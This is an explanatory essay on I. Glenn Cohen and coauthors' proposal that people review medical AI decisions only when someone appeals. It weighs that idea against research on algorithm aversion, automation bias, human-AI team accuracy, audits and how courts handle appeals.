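# I. Glenn Cohen and coauthors' proposal that humans review medical AI decisions only on appeal

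## What the 2023 article proposes and why

"Human in the loop" means any arrangement in which a person has a role in a decision that an AI system helps make. In medicine, the system may predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge, rank embryos for implantation, or order a kidney waiting list. Most discussion concerns first-stage review, in which a person, usually a clinician, checks each output before it takes effect.

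First-stage review is an attempt to settle a conflict between institutions, which want AI because it can make many decisions cheaply, and much of the public, which wants an expert to judge. Wadley, in *The algorithm will see you now?*, described a survey in which US adults were more likely to choose medical AI if a clinician was present. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) put the difference at 18.4%, though the AI's accuracy mattered more to respondents than any other listed factor. Policymakers tend to respond by adding a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", in which someone worried about what an algorithm cannot do adds a human to make up for it. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". *Balancing Innovation and Control*,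 a 2025 article on the European Union's AI Act, is a typical medical example. It recommends that clinicians verify AI-generated answers but concedes that checking every output is impractical.

If a person has to read every case, much of the saving from automation disappears. Cohen, Babic and colleagues proposed keeping the human reviewer but bringing them in only on appeal, in *How AI can learn from the law*, published in npj Digital Medicine in August 2023.

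The six authors work in law, philosophy and business. I. Glenn Cohen, a professor at Harvard Law School, specialises in health law and bioethics. He handled appeals for the US Justice Department before he became an academic and has sat on the ethics committee of the national organ transplantation network, so he has experience in the areas behind both the court analogy and the kidney example. Boris Babic, then in Toronto and now at the University of Hong Kong, combines data science, law and philosophy. Sara Gerke, now at the University of Illinois College of Law, studies the legal and ethical problems of AI in health care. The other three were at INSEAD, the business school: Qiong Xia as a doctoral candidate in decision sciences, Theodoros Evgeniou as a professor of technology and business, and Klaus Wertenbroch as a professor of marketing who works on behavioural economics. They ran no experiment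 and used no data, basing their argument on earlier research in psychology and the comparison with the courts.

### Where the person comes in

Under the arrangement that Cohen and colleagues call "human on appeal", the AI system makes the decision, and a person reviews it afterwards only if someone affected asks. Otherwise, the decision stands. In their poster *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023) distinguish "ex-ante" oversight, which happens before a decision reaches the individual, from an "ex-post" appeal, which happens after.

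Cohen and colleagues assume that many, perhaps most, health-care organisations already want a human involved, and they ask where in the process and when. They do not try to prove that a human should be involved, so some of their reasons favour appeals only over other forms of human review. For example, appeals cost less than checking every decision, but that is no reason to prefer them to having no human at all. The case against letting the AI decide alone has to rest on their other reasons, chiefly those about exceptional cases and moral judgment.

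The patient, a relative, the patient's own doctor, an insurer, or anyone else affected by the decision may appeal, as may someone acting for them. The review takes place inside the organisation, as part of its ordinary risk management, before in-house lawyers get involved or anyone sues. Cohen and colleagues compare it to customer support, with a team that handles disputed AI decisions instead of returns and repairs. An organisation could also formalise the process as a kind of out-of-court dispute resolution. Unlike a court of appeal, which works for neither party, a hospital's review team works for the hospital.

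Cohen and his coauthors think the design fits best where a scarce resource has to go to one person and not another. Economists call such resources rival goods, and the medical examples are organs, ventilators, vaccine doses and hospital beds. A patient wants the bed, the insurer wants to contain costs, and an ethics board may be thinking of the community, so a patient who is turned down has good reason to suspect that the decision was unfair. A clear route of appeal gives that patient a way to challenge it.

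Scarcity also complicates appeals, because a patient who wins an appeal for a kidney moves someone else down the list. That other patient is "affected" too and, under the proposal's wording, could presumably appeal in turn, but Cohen and colleagues do not work out how a reviewer would consider the two claims together. A patient who needs a ventilator tonight may also have no time for an appeal, whereas a clinic can freeze an embryo while someone reconsiders the decision.

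Most of the examples come from medicine, but Cohen and his coauthors intend the argument to apply also to lenders, schools, employers and other institutions that use AI to predict and select.

### Cost, missing facts and a say in the decision

Cohen and his coauthors begin with cost and scale. If only some people appeal, experts review only those cases, so the same number of experts can cover far more decisions. The savings are largest where expertise is expensive or hard to find.

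The amount of expert time saved by reviewing only appeals depends on two quantities that the article does not estimate: the share of decisions that people appeal (*a*) and the time for one appeal divided by the time for one routine check (*k*). Appeals save work as long as *a* × *k* is less than 1. Suppose a hospital system makes 10,000 decisions a year and people appeal 3% of them. Its experts review 300 cases instead of 10,000, but each case takes longer than a routine check because the reviewer has to hear an argument and perhaps find new facts. If an appeal takes ten times as long, the total work is 30% of what checking every decision would need. Cohen and colleagues expect *a* to be small, especially if the process includes limits and costs of the kind that courts impose. A small *a* is good only if it means that the AI made few mistakes. It could also mean that people with good grounds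 did not appeal, and the experts' workload would be the same in both cases.

Another benefit is that appeals can reveal information the model lacks. A model uses the variables its designers gave it, and a clinician who validates its output is often looking at the same record, but the patient may know something that isn't there. When an appeal reveals such a fact, the reviewer can correct that decision, and the organisation can consider adding the variable to the model, which would improve later decisions for people who never appeal. This seems right, but the information will be skewed because people appeal against refusals, and a patient who got a bed by mistake is unlikely to point out the missing variable that explains it.

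Cohen and colleagues next argue that appeals give the people subject to a decision a voice, and so some control over the process. They regard a lack of trust and control as a main cause of algorithm aversion, which is people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than a human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) and tested one cause of it in five studies. In the first, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done. Before the forecasts that counted, some participants saw how a statistical model performed on 15 applicants, some saw how they themselves performed, some saw both and some saw neither. Each then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose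 it, even if they had seen it outperform them. They lost confidence faster in a model than in a person who made the same mistake.

The evidence that control helps comes from a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), which found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Applying this finding to appeals requires an inference, because participants in those experiments were making the forecasts and adjusted the numbers themselves, whereas a patient who appeals is the subject of the forecast and asks a stranger to reconsider it. Also, if seeing an algorithm err is what puts people off it, a procedure that exposes its errors may reduce trust in it, a possibility that Cohen and colleagues do not discuss.

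They illustrate this reason with fertility treatment. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic creates several embryos and a specialist decides which to implant. AI can rank the embryos using microscope images. If the AI judges a patient's embryos unsuitable, and she is young or has plenty of money, she may be content to let that decision be final because she can begin another cycle. For an older patient with few eggs left, or one who cannot pay for another cycle, accepting the AI's judgment may mean never having a child, and she may badly want an embryologist to look again.

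The AI in this example may be equally accurate for both women, but a mistake would matter more to one of them. First-stage review would take the same amount of the embryologist's time for each. A right of appeal lets the patient decide when a second look is worthwhile, and she knows better than the clinic's software what this cycle means to her. Later research also suggests that people may be reluctant to accept AI in this setting. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no*, which summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies, reports that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and do not feel that the task calls for personal treatment.

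### What a person at the first stage can do to accuracy

Cohen and colleagues also argue that first-stage review, besides being expensive, can make decisions worse. People judge badly in unfamiliar settings, give weight to misleading information, and are less consistent than an algorithm, which returns the same answer for the same inputs.

This rests on a long line of research that began with the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl asked whether an expert's judgment or a formula built on past cases better predicts what will happen to a person. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the history, and the earliest study it describes shows that even a crude formula can beat expert judgment. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men who came before the Illinois parole board,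 such as age, type of offence and whether they had ever held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added up the scores. His predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. His predictions that a man would violate it were right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess's method gave a prediction for everyone.

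Later reviews reached similar conclusions. According to Recht, a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 comparisons found that formulas beat clinicians by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, did about as well in 48%, and did clearly worse in fewer than 6%. A second meta-analysis, from 2006, found that 52% of 48 comparisons favoured the formula, 10% favoured the clinician, and the rest showed little difference.

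Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from how researchers score predictions. They judge a forecaster by the average over many cases, and they give the clinician and the formula the same data. If 70 of 100 parolees with identical records will stay out of trouble, predicting success for all 100 is right 70% of the time. A psychiatrist who feels that 30 of them will fail, but has only the record to go on, will on average be right in only 58 cases (70% of the 70 he expects to succeed and 30% of the 30 he expects to fail). Nobody can do better on average than predicting the group's more common outcome without information that distinguishes one parolee from another.

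Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, and he thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. The claim also required both sides to work from the same facts. A clinician who rereads the file that the model has already processed is in the psychiatrist's position and will probably make the decision less accurate. A reviewer who hears from the patient that the file is wrong or incomplete has information that the model lacked. Meehl's evidence therefore counts against routine checking and against appeals that merely ask another person to look at the same scan, but much less against appeals that bring in something new.

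A first-stage reviewer can also fail by accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. In two experiments on legal decisions, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* compared people who judged a case before seeing an AI assessment with people who saw the assessment first. When the assessment was wrong, those who had judged first came closer to what the testimony indicated. In medicine, a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that a clinician working with an AI model did not always do better than the model alone. But the legal experiments also raise a problem for appeals, because anyone who hears an appeal already knows the AI's decision.

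### Moral judgment and the exceptional case

Cohen and colleagues say least about morality. They claim that a reviewer on appeal can weigh moral considerations more carefully, so that an organisation does not try to "automate morality" or end up with an unduly technocratic system. This makes sense in a single case, where a reviewer can hear why a rule is cruel to someone and relax it. But a rule for allocating kidneys has moral choices built into it from the start, such as how much a long wait should count against a better chance of survival, and those choices govern everyone who does not appeal. Cohen and colleagues do allow a reviewer to reconsider the whole model where its fairness is in doubt, and their moral argument depends heavily on reviewers doing so.

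Their last reason is that human reviewers can correct the AI's errors in unusual cases on appeal without having to review the usual ones. Their example is a patient in Hawaii who needs a kidney. An algorithm that sets priorities for transplants may properly factor in the distance between the deceased donor and the recipient, since distance affects how long the organ takes to arrive. But Hawaii is so far from the continental United States that the wait for the organ to arrive is exceptionally long. A reviewer might conclude that this justifies a different outcome from the algorithm's.

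Cohen and colleagues present this as a broken-leg cue, a rare fact that decides a case but is missing from the statistical model. The name comes from an example of Meehl's. A table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance of his going near zero. The table will still give 90%, because broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them.

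Hawaii is an imperfect example of a broken leg. The model already includes distance, and Hawaii's location is well known, so the designers could write a rule for its patients before any of them appealed. The case illustrates a formula that works over the range where most of the data lie but fails at the edge. An appeal is still useful there, mainly because it can get the formula fixed. Later Hawaiian patients shouldn't have to make the same argument as the first. A better example would be a fact about one person that no designer could have listed in advance, such as a sibling having just agreed to donate a kidney.

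The timing of review matters for facts of that kind. A clinician who checks every output has to notice the one broken leg among hundreds of ordinary cases. Under human on appeal, the man with the broken leg reports it himself. This seems to be the best argument in the article. It combines the discovery of missing variables, the unreliability of first-stage reviewers and the correction of exceptions, which the authors list separately.

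The case for letting humans make exceptions needs two qualifications. First, Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes spot a real exception, but he insisted on counting how often they were right when they thought they had. People see exceptions where there are none, and a reviewer who grants too many will do worse than the formula. An organisation that adopted human on appeal would therefore need to follow up the decisions it overturned. Second, Cohen and colleagues expected humans to handle case-specific information that is hard to quantify and so never reaches the AI, but Recht points out that large language models can now process detailed health records and that the range of machine-readable material keeps growing. A model could also read a patient's letter of appeal, which weakens the case for a human reader. There would still be reason to invite the letter, because a model cannot use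 facts that nobody has recorded.

### The evidence the authors did not have

Research in social psychology had long suggested that people find a procedure fairer when it offers an appeal, but Cohen and colleagues knew of little direct evidence comparing different ways of involving humans in AI decisions. The one exception they cited was an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman on letting users appeal to an internal review board. Cohen and colleagues expected such evidence to be hard to gather while the systems were so new, and they offered their proposal partly to encourage the research.

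They also limit their claim to "many cases". The best design for organ donation may not suit consumer credit, and they leave the form of the process and the human's role in it to context and future work. They give no test for which decisions should keep a clinician at the first stage. The need for one is easy to overlook in their examples, because the IVF patient and the patient in Hawaii both know that the decision went against them. A patient whose scan the AI wrongly labels as clear has no reason to appeal.

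## Whether a clinician should check every decision instead

The best reason for first-stage review is that an AI may miss a tumour on a scan. A radiologist who looks at every scan might find the tumour while it is still treatable, but a patient who is told the scan is clear may learn of the mistake only after the disease has spread. The same reason applies to other errors that look like good news to the patient.

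Medical organisations give other reasons. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* (2026) call for people with the relevant expertise to make the final clinical choices, and for more human oversight where the possible harm is greater. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Emergencies are a reason to involve a clinician at the first stage, because they leave no time for an appeal.

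The clinician has just examined the patient and may also have information that the model lacks. When a clinician checks every decision, somebody is also answerable for the result. Cohen himself said in a 2025 interview, The Regulatory Review's *Examining the Evolving Landscape of Medical AI*, that physicians are ultimately responsible for a medical decision, although few reported lawsuits against them over AI have succeeded.

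Some trial evidence suggests that the check works. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, and reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up content. They caught most of these, and cardiologists with AMIE made fewer errors overall. But the trial did not test AMIE without a cardiologist, so it can't show that the pair did better than AMIE would have alone.

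### How often the check catches a mistake

AMIA concedes that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because the clinician has limited information and may not understand how the tool works. W. Nicholson Price, one of the three scholars who described the MABA-MABA trap, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) that physicians are poorly prepared for the oversight that regulators and hospitals leave to them. Many lack the time or training to find an AI's errors, he told Michigan Law, and people learn to defer to a machine that is usually right. Often no suitable clinician is available. If a tool can do an ophthalmologist's job but needs an ophthalmologist to confirm each answer, a clinic without one gains nothing from it. Appeals would ease that problem, since a clinic could send a few disputed cases to a distant specialist more easily than it could send every case.

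Clinicians may also feel pressure to accept an AI output they disagree with. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the output may lead to a needless biopsy, but overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the tool was right. The pressure is presumably weaker when the AI finds nothing and the clinician is worried, because ordering another test is the cautious choice. If so, first-stage review may be better at catching false reassurance, which appeals miss, than false alarms.

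An experiment with mammograms suggests how often reviewers catch an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

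The experienced readers therefore put right nearly half of the AI's mistakes, which looks like a strong argument for having them there. But they also gave the wrong rating in nearly 18% of the cases where the AI was right. Call the AI's error rate *e*, the share of its errors that a reader corrects *c*, and the share of its correct answers that the reader spoils *s*. Checking every case raises accuracy only if

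*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

With the experienced readers' figures, the AI would have to be wrong more than 28% of the time, and with the inexperienced readers' figures, more than half the time.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the reader corrects only missed cancers and adds only needless recalls, and a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless recall. Checking is then worthwhile once the AI is wrong about 4% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since the AI was simulated and readers might behave differently with a tool that rarely errs. But they show that first-stage review can be the right policy even when it lowers overall accuracy.

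The formula also supports review on appeal. If people mostly appeal when something has gone wrong, *e* is higher among appealed cases than among all cases, so having a reviewer check only appealed cases may help even if the same reviewer would do harm by checking every case.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as in first-stage review. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

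That average combines two opposite results. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One group of researchers found both results. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust it.

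Suppose that people appeal 3% of decisions about hotel reviews, that the appealed cases are typical, and that the reviewer does no better than an unaided person. Overall accuracy would fall from 73% to about 72.5%, whereas checking every case lowers it by four percentage points. With the birds, appeals at the same rate would add only three points even if every appealed decision were wrong and the reviewer corrected them all. Checking every case adds 17. Human on appeal limits how much a reviewer can lower or raise accuracy, so on accuracy alone it suits tasks at which the AI is already better than the reviewer.

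The pattern is the same with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the experiments that also tested AI alone, they trailed the better of person alone and AI alone by 0.35. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. The finding is mildly encouraging for Cohen and colleagues, who present appeals as a division of labour, but reviewing a few finished decisions is not quite the same as splitting up a task.

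Medical studies have had similar results. A 2025 meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues found that clinicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) analyzed 8,723 judgments by individual clinicians across six clinical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. The gap was small in the melanoma setting, where AI support improved the clinicians' score by about 0.08 and left them about 0.02 behind the AI.

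The evidence from randomised trials is less clear. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians consulted an AI system for either a first or a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI, but the margin of error was so wide that either could have had a large advantage.

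*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits from human-AI teams. This doesn't conflict with the points above if the teams were compared with clinicians working alone. A hospital choosing between first-stage review and human review on appeal needs to know how the teams compare with the AI alone.

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA opinion piece of August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla take the most radical position. They argue that in mental work such as diagnosis and choosing treatments, AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, and that having a human correct the AI will probably make care worse. Their evidence, as reported by Medical Economics, includes a comparison in which OpenAI's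 o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

The piece goes further than Cohen and colleagues would want. If physicians worsen a better AI's decisions by overriding them, they can do so on appeal too, though less often. Emanuel and his coauthors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. The physician Sumant Ranji takes up that weakness in a reply, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, arguing that doing better on a measurable task does not necessarily mean better care. He cites a trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned clinical officers to work with or without an AI assistant. The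 assistant improved their decisions and records, but ReachMD reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without, which was not a significant difference. Because a clinician stayed in charge throughout, the trial did not test how the AI would have done alone. Its results still suggest caution about accuracy scores, including those that favour removing the clinician.

### Other ways to replace the routine check

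The critics of first-stage review write about clinicians in the loop in general, so their work is relevant to the 2023 proposal but isn't a reply to it. They also propose different remedies. Price wants regulators to test medical AI with minimal help from clinicians, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* explains. Price also wants experts to audit random samples once the AI is in use. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel propose licensing autonomous clinical AI somewhat as states license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*.

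An audit can find scans that the AI wrongly cleared, because the auditor doesn't wait for a complaint, but it won't find many. If an AI wrongly clears one scan in 500 and experts recheck a random 300, they have about a 45% chance of seeing at least one such error. An audit mainly measures how good a hospital's model is and does little for most of the patients whose scans it misread, while an appeal can change the outcome for the person who brings it. A hospital that relied on appeals would need audits as well.

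Another option is for clinicians to review only the cases the AI is uncertain about. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, whose team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI assistance did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. Rajpurkar suggested that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest. This would save much of the labour that human on appeal saves, and would send some doubtful "clear" scans to a radiologist even if the patient suspected nothing. It would miss the AI's confident errors and give the patient no say.

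Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen would improve human oversight. In a 2026 commentary, which Duke Health summarises in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they argue that a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Human on appeal gives reviewers more time for each case because they have fewer cases to review. But it limits their ability to intervene if the decision has already taken effect. For example, they can't give a patient a kidney that surgeons have already transplanted into someone else.

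Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues put more weight on who bears responsibility. In a Lancet article summarised in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), they argue that clinicians' approval of AI outputs is often symbolic and that liability should shift to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They also want community bodies with the power to suspend a harmful system. Appeals to a hospital's own review team would give patients a say in their own cases but no power to suspend the system.

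Cohen's later interviews don't change the proposal much. He doesn't mention appeals in the 2025 interview or in *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, a January 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette. In 2025 he said that AI and physicians both make errors and show bias, and that the real question is what combination of the two would do better. He also recommended auditing AI after deployment, since even carefully designed AI can turn out to be biased. In 2026 he focused on the cost of monitoring, and said he had heard that vetting one complex algorithm can cost a hospital system $300,000 to $500,000. That would add to the cost of any arrangement in which the AI decides first.

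In 2025, Cohen pointed out that patients may never be told that AI was involved in their care. This is awkward for the proposal, because a patient who believes that a doctor turned her down may not know that there is an AI decision to appeal.

### A reviewer who already knows the AI's answer

The legal experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* show how much it can matter whether people see an AI's answer before making their own judgment. In the first experiment, 150 adults in Spain read witness statements in three mock criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also rated each case, and its rating in the last case contradicted the statements. In that case, 66.2% of the participants who gave their rating before seeing the AI's were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the AI's rating first.

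The next step is more worrying for appeals. The participants who had judged first now saw the AI's wrong rating, and the experimenters asked them to confirm or change it. The share giving the right answer fell to 43.2%, not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. Only 10 of the 74 who had judged first ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose "medium". A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found that the advantage of judging first disappeared once participants saw the AI's errors.

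If reviewers on appeal react the same way, a wrong decision by the AI will mostly make them less sure. But a patient either gets the hospital bed or doesn't, and an unsure reviewer will probably let the decision stand. Hiding the AI's answer from reviewers would be hard, because people appeal against refusals, so the appeal reveals that the AI refused. The experimenters suggest that a person should judge first, with the AI giving a second opinion and another person or a committee settling any disagreement, but that would again require a person for every case.

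The participants were lay people, and the evidence from medicine is more mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that in Liu's meta-analysis, clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians became substantially more accurate with AI, whether they worked in sequence with it or at the same time, but some abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing wrong advice.

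The mock trials also left out the person who brings an appeal. Nobody argued that the AI was wrong or presented a fact it had lacked, so the results apply mainly to appeals in which someone only asks for a second look.

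## How appeals would be run and whether they would catch the errors

How much an appeal adds to a second look depends on what the reviewer may reconsider, who the reviewer is and which patients manage to appeal. Cohen and colleagues take their ideas about these matters from the US federal courts. A single judge, sometimes with a jury, decides a case in one of 94 district courts. The loser can appeal to a circuit court, where three judges hear the case. Whoever loses there can ask the Supreme Court's nine justices to hear it, but they mostly choose which cases they take.

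### How far the reviewer should defer

Circuit judges decide some questions "de novo", giving no weight to the trial judge's answer. On others they overturn the trial judge only for "clear error". Lawyers call the level of deference the standard of review, and it depends on which judge is better placed to answer the question. The trial judge watched the witnesses testify, while the circuit judges are well suited to pure questions of law.

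Cohen and colleagues would apply the same test to people and AI. The AI may be more accurate than a human reviewer at judging whether a spot on an X-ray needs a closer look, so the reviewer should step in only for clear error. People could review the whole model de novo, without deferring to earlier decisions, when the question is whether it is unfair or predicts the wrong thing, because that takes moral and legal judgment.

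The comparison with courts fails when a patient brings new evidence. A US appeals court normally works from the trial record and hears no new witnesses, so the trial judge knows at least as much about the facts. A patient appealing an AI's decision may bring a fact the AI never had, and it makes no sense for the reviewer to defer to the AI on that point. A sensible rule, though Cohen and his coauthors don't state it, would be to defer when the patient only disputes how the AI read the scan and to decide afresh when the patient adds new information.

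Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a more exact account of what should win an appeal. They show that standard explanations of a model's output, such as a statement of what change in the applicant's details would have changed the result, can at most reveal that the model errs on some similar case, not that it erred on this one. Three kinds of evidence justify a reversal by the decision-maker's own standards: wrong data about the person, a neglected fact that overrules the prediction (like a broken leg), and conflicting predictions about the person from models that the evidence supports equally well.

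Disagreement among models is useful for the X-ray, where the patient usually has nothing to add. If equally good models disagree about a scan, the result depended partly on which one the hospital happened to buy. The hospital could run disputed scans through several models and have a human fully review those on which the models disagree.

### Specialist panels and pooled cases

Cohen and colleagues suggest that an organisation could send all appeals about one type of AI to the same team. The team would improve with practice, and its decisions could guide developers as precedents guide judges. Similarly, US patent appeals go to a single specialised court whose judges tend to know more science and patent law, while most other federal appeals go to one of 12 regional circuit courts. Medicine already has similar bodies. Research ethics boards, which review proposed studies, become familiar with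 a field such as HIV drugs and informally follow their own earlier decisions. At a tumor board, cancer specialists meet to agree on treatment for a complicated case.

If many hospitals use the same AI, an outside body could hear appeals from all of them, much as an accounting firm audits many companies. It would see more cases than any one hospital and would not work for the hospital whose decision it was reviewing. But hospitals may have adjusted the AI to their own patients, and sending cases out raises questions about privacy and legal liability. As a compromise, each hospital could run its own appeals using a common template and report what happens in them.

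Courts can also combine cases, for example when a car-hire company has added hidden fees to many customers' bills. Pooling appeals could reveal a fault that no single case shows. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a "hospital readmission algorithm" that produced racially biased results. The example suits their point, but they describe the algorithm incorrectly. The algorithm, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, ranked patients by how much their care would cost and did not predict readmission. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments.

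Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Removing this gap in a simulation raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The gap arose because care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, partly owing to unequal access to care.

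A Black patient with five chronic conditions who just missed the cut-off could show a reviewer that she was ill, but so could some White patients who missed it, and the reviewer would probably find her predicted costs about right. Hundreds of such appeals might arouse suspicion. To prove the bias, though, a panel would have to compare these patients with the healthier White patients who got in, and those patients would have no reason to appeal. The panel would therefore have to audit the records of everyone the algorithm scored.

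Cohen and colleagues think human reviewers may spot this kind of error more easily, although they admit that it is hard to detect. The original study gives some reason for doubt. The algorithm referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have produced 26.9%. But these doctors saw one patient at a time, so a panel reviewing hundreds of cases together might do better.

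### Who manages to appeal

To limit the number of reviews, Cohen and his coauthors consider letting the panel choose its cases, as the Supreme Court does. They also consider a flat fee, a penalty for frivolous appeals and a charge on whoever loses. But they worry that only well-resourced people will appeal, so they suggest free "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders, and perhaps a payment to those who win. The payment is loosely analogous to the share of recovered money that a US law gives people who report fraud against the government. They say the choice of tools depends on how well patients can judge the merits of their own cases.

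Fees would work badly in the paper's IVF example, because patients who cannot afford another cycle have the most to lose from the AI's decision and are also the least able to pay for an appeal. Charging only patients who lose their appeals would discourage weak appeals more than strong ones, but a poor patient who is unsure of her case may not take the risk. Letting the panel choose which appeals to hear would avoid this problem, though someone would still have to read the requests, and patients who write well would have an advantage.

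Helping patients write appeals has become easier since 2023. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes AI tools, some of them free, that use a patient's medical information and plan documents to draft appeals against insurers. These tools should help people with good cases who would otherwise give up, but they will also make weak appeals easier to file.

Some patients need more than a letter to contest a decision. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, examined 31 US lawsuits and reported harms involving AI in patient care. When tools that doctors used worked badly, developers mostly withdrew them after complaints. When insurers or state agencies used AI to cut or refuse care, patients had to go to court, often in class actions or with an advocacy group's support. These cases suggest that an appeal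 assistant may need the skills of a lawyer, although the databases they came from would miss disputes that people settled quietly.

The patient also has to know enough to object. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, call a bare right to contest a diagnosis "empty", because just saying "I disagree" accomplishes nothing. They list 13 things that a patient should be able to find out. These cover the patient's own data, including where it came from, and how developers trained the system and tested it for bias. They also include how accurate the system is, which findings mattered most, what the alternative diagnoses are and how probable each one is, and what would lead to a reconsideration. The rest concern what the AI did, what people did and who is legally responsible.

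Ploug and Holm would require a hospital to tell every patient when AI has given advice, but to supply the rest of this information only to those who contest. The hospital could keep an accurate model rather than switch to a simpler one, since nothing on the list requires a person to follow each step of the calculation. They add that the requirements could reasonably be stronger where interests conflict. They have law and finance in mind, but the point applies equally to allocating kidneys and hospital beds.

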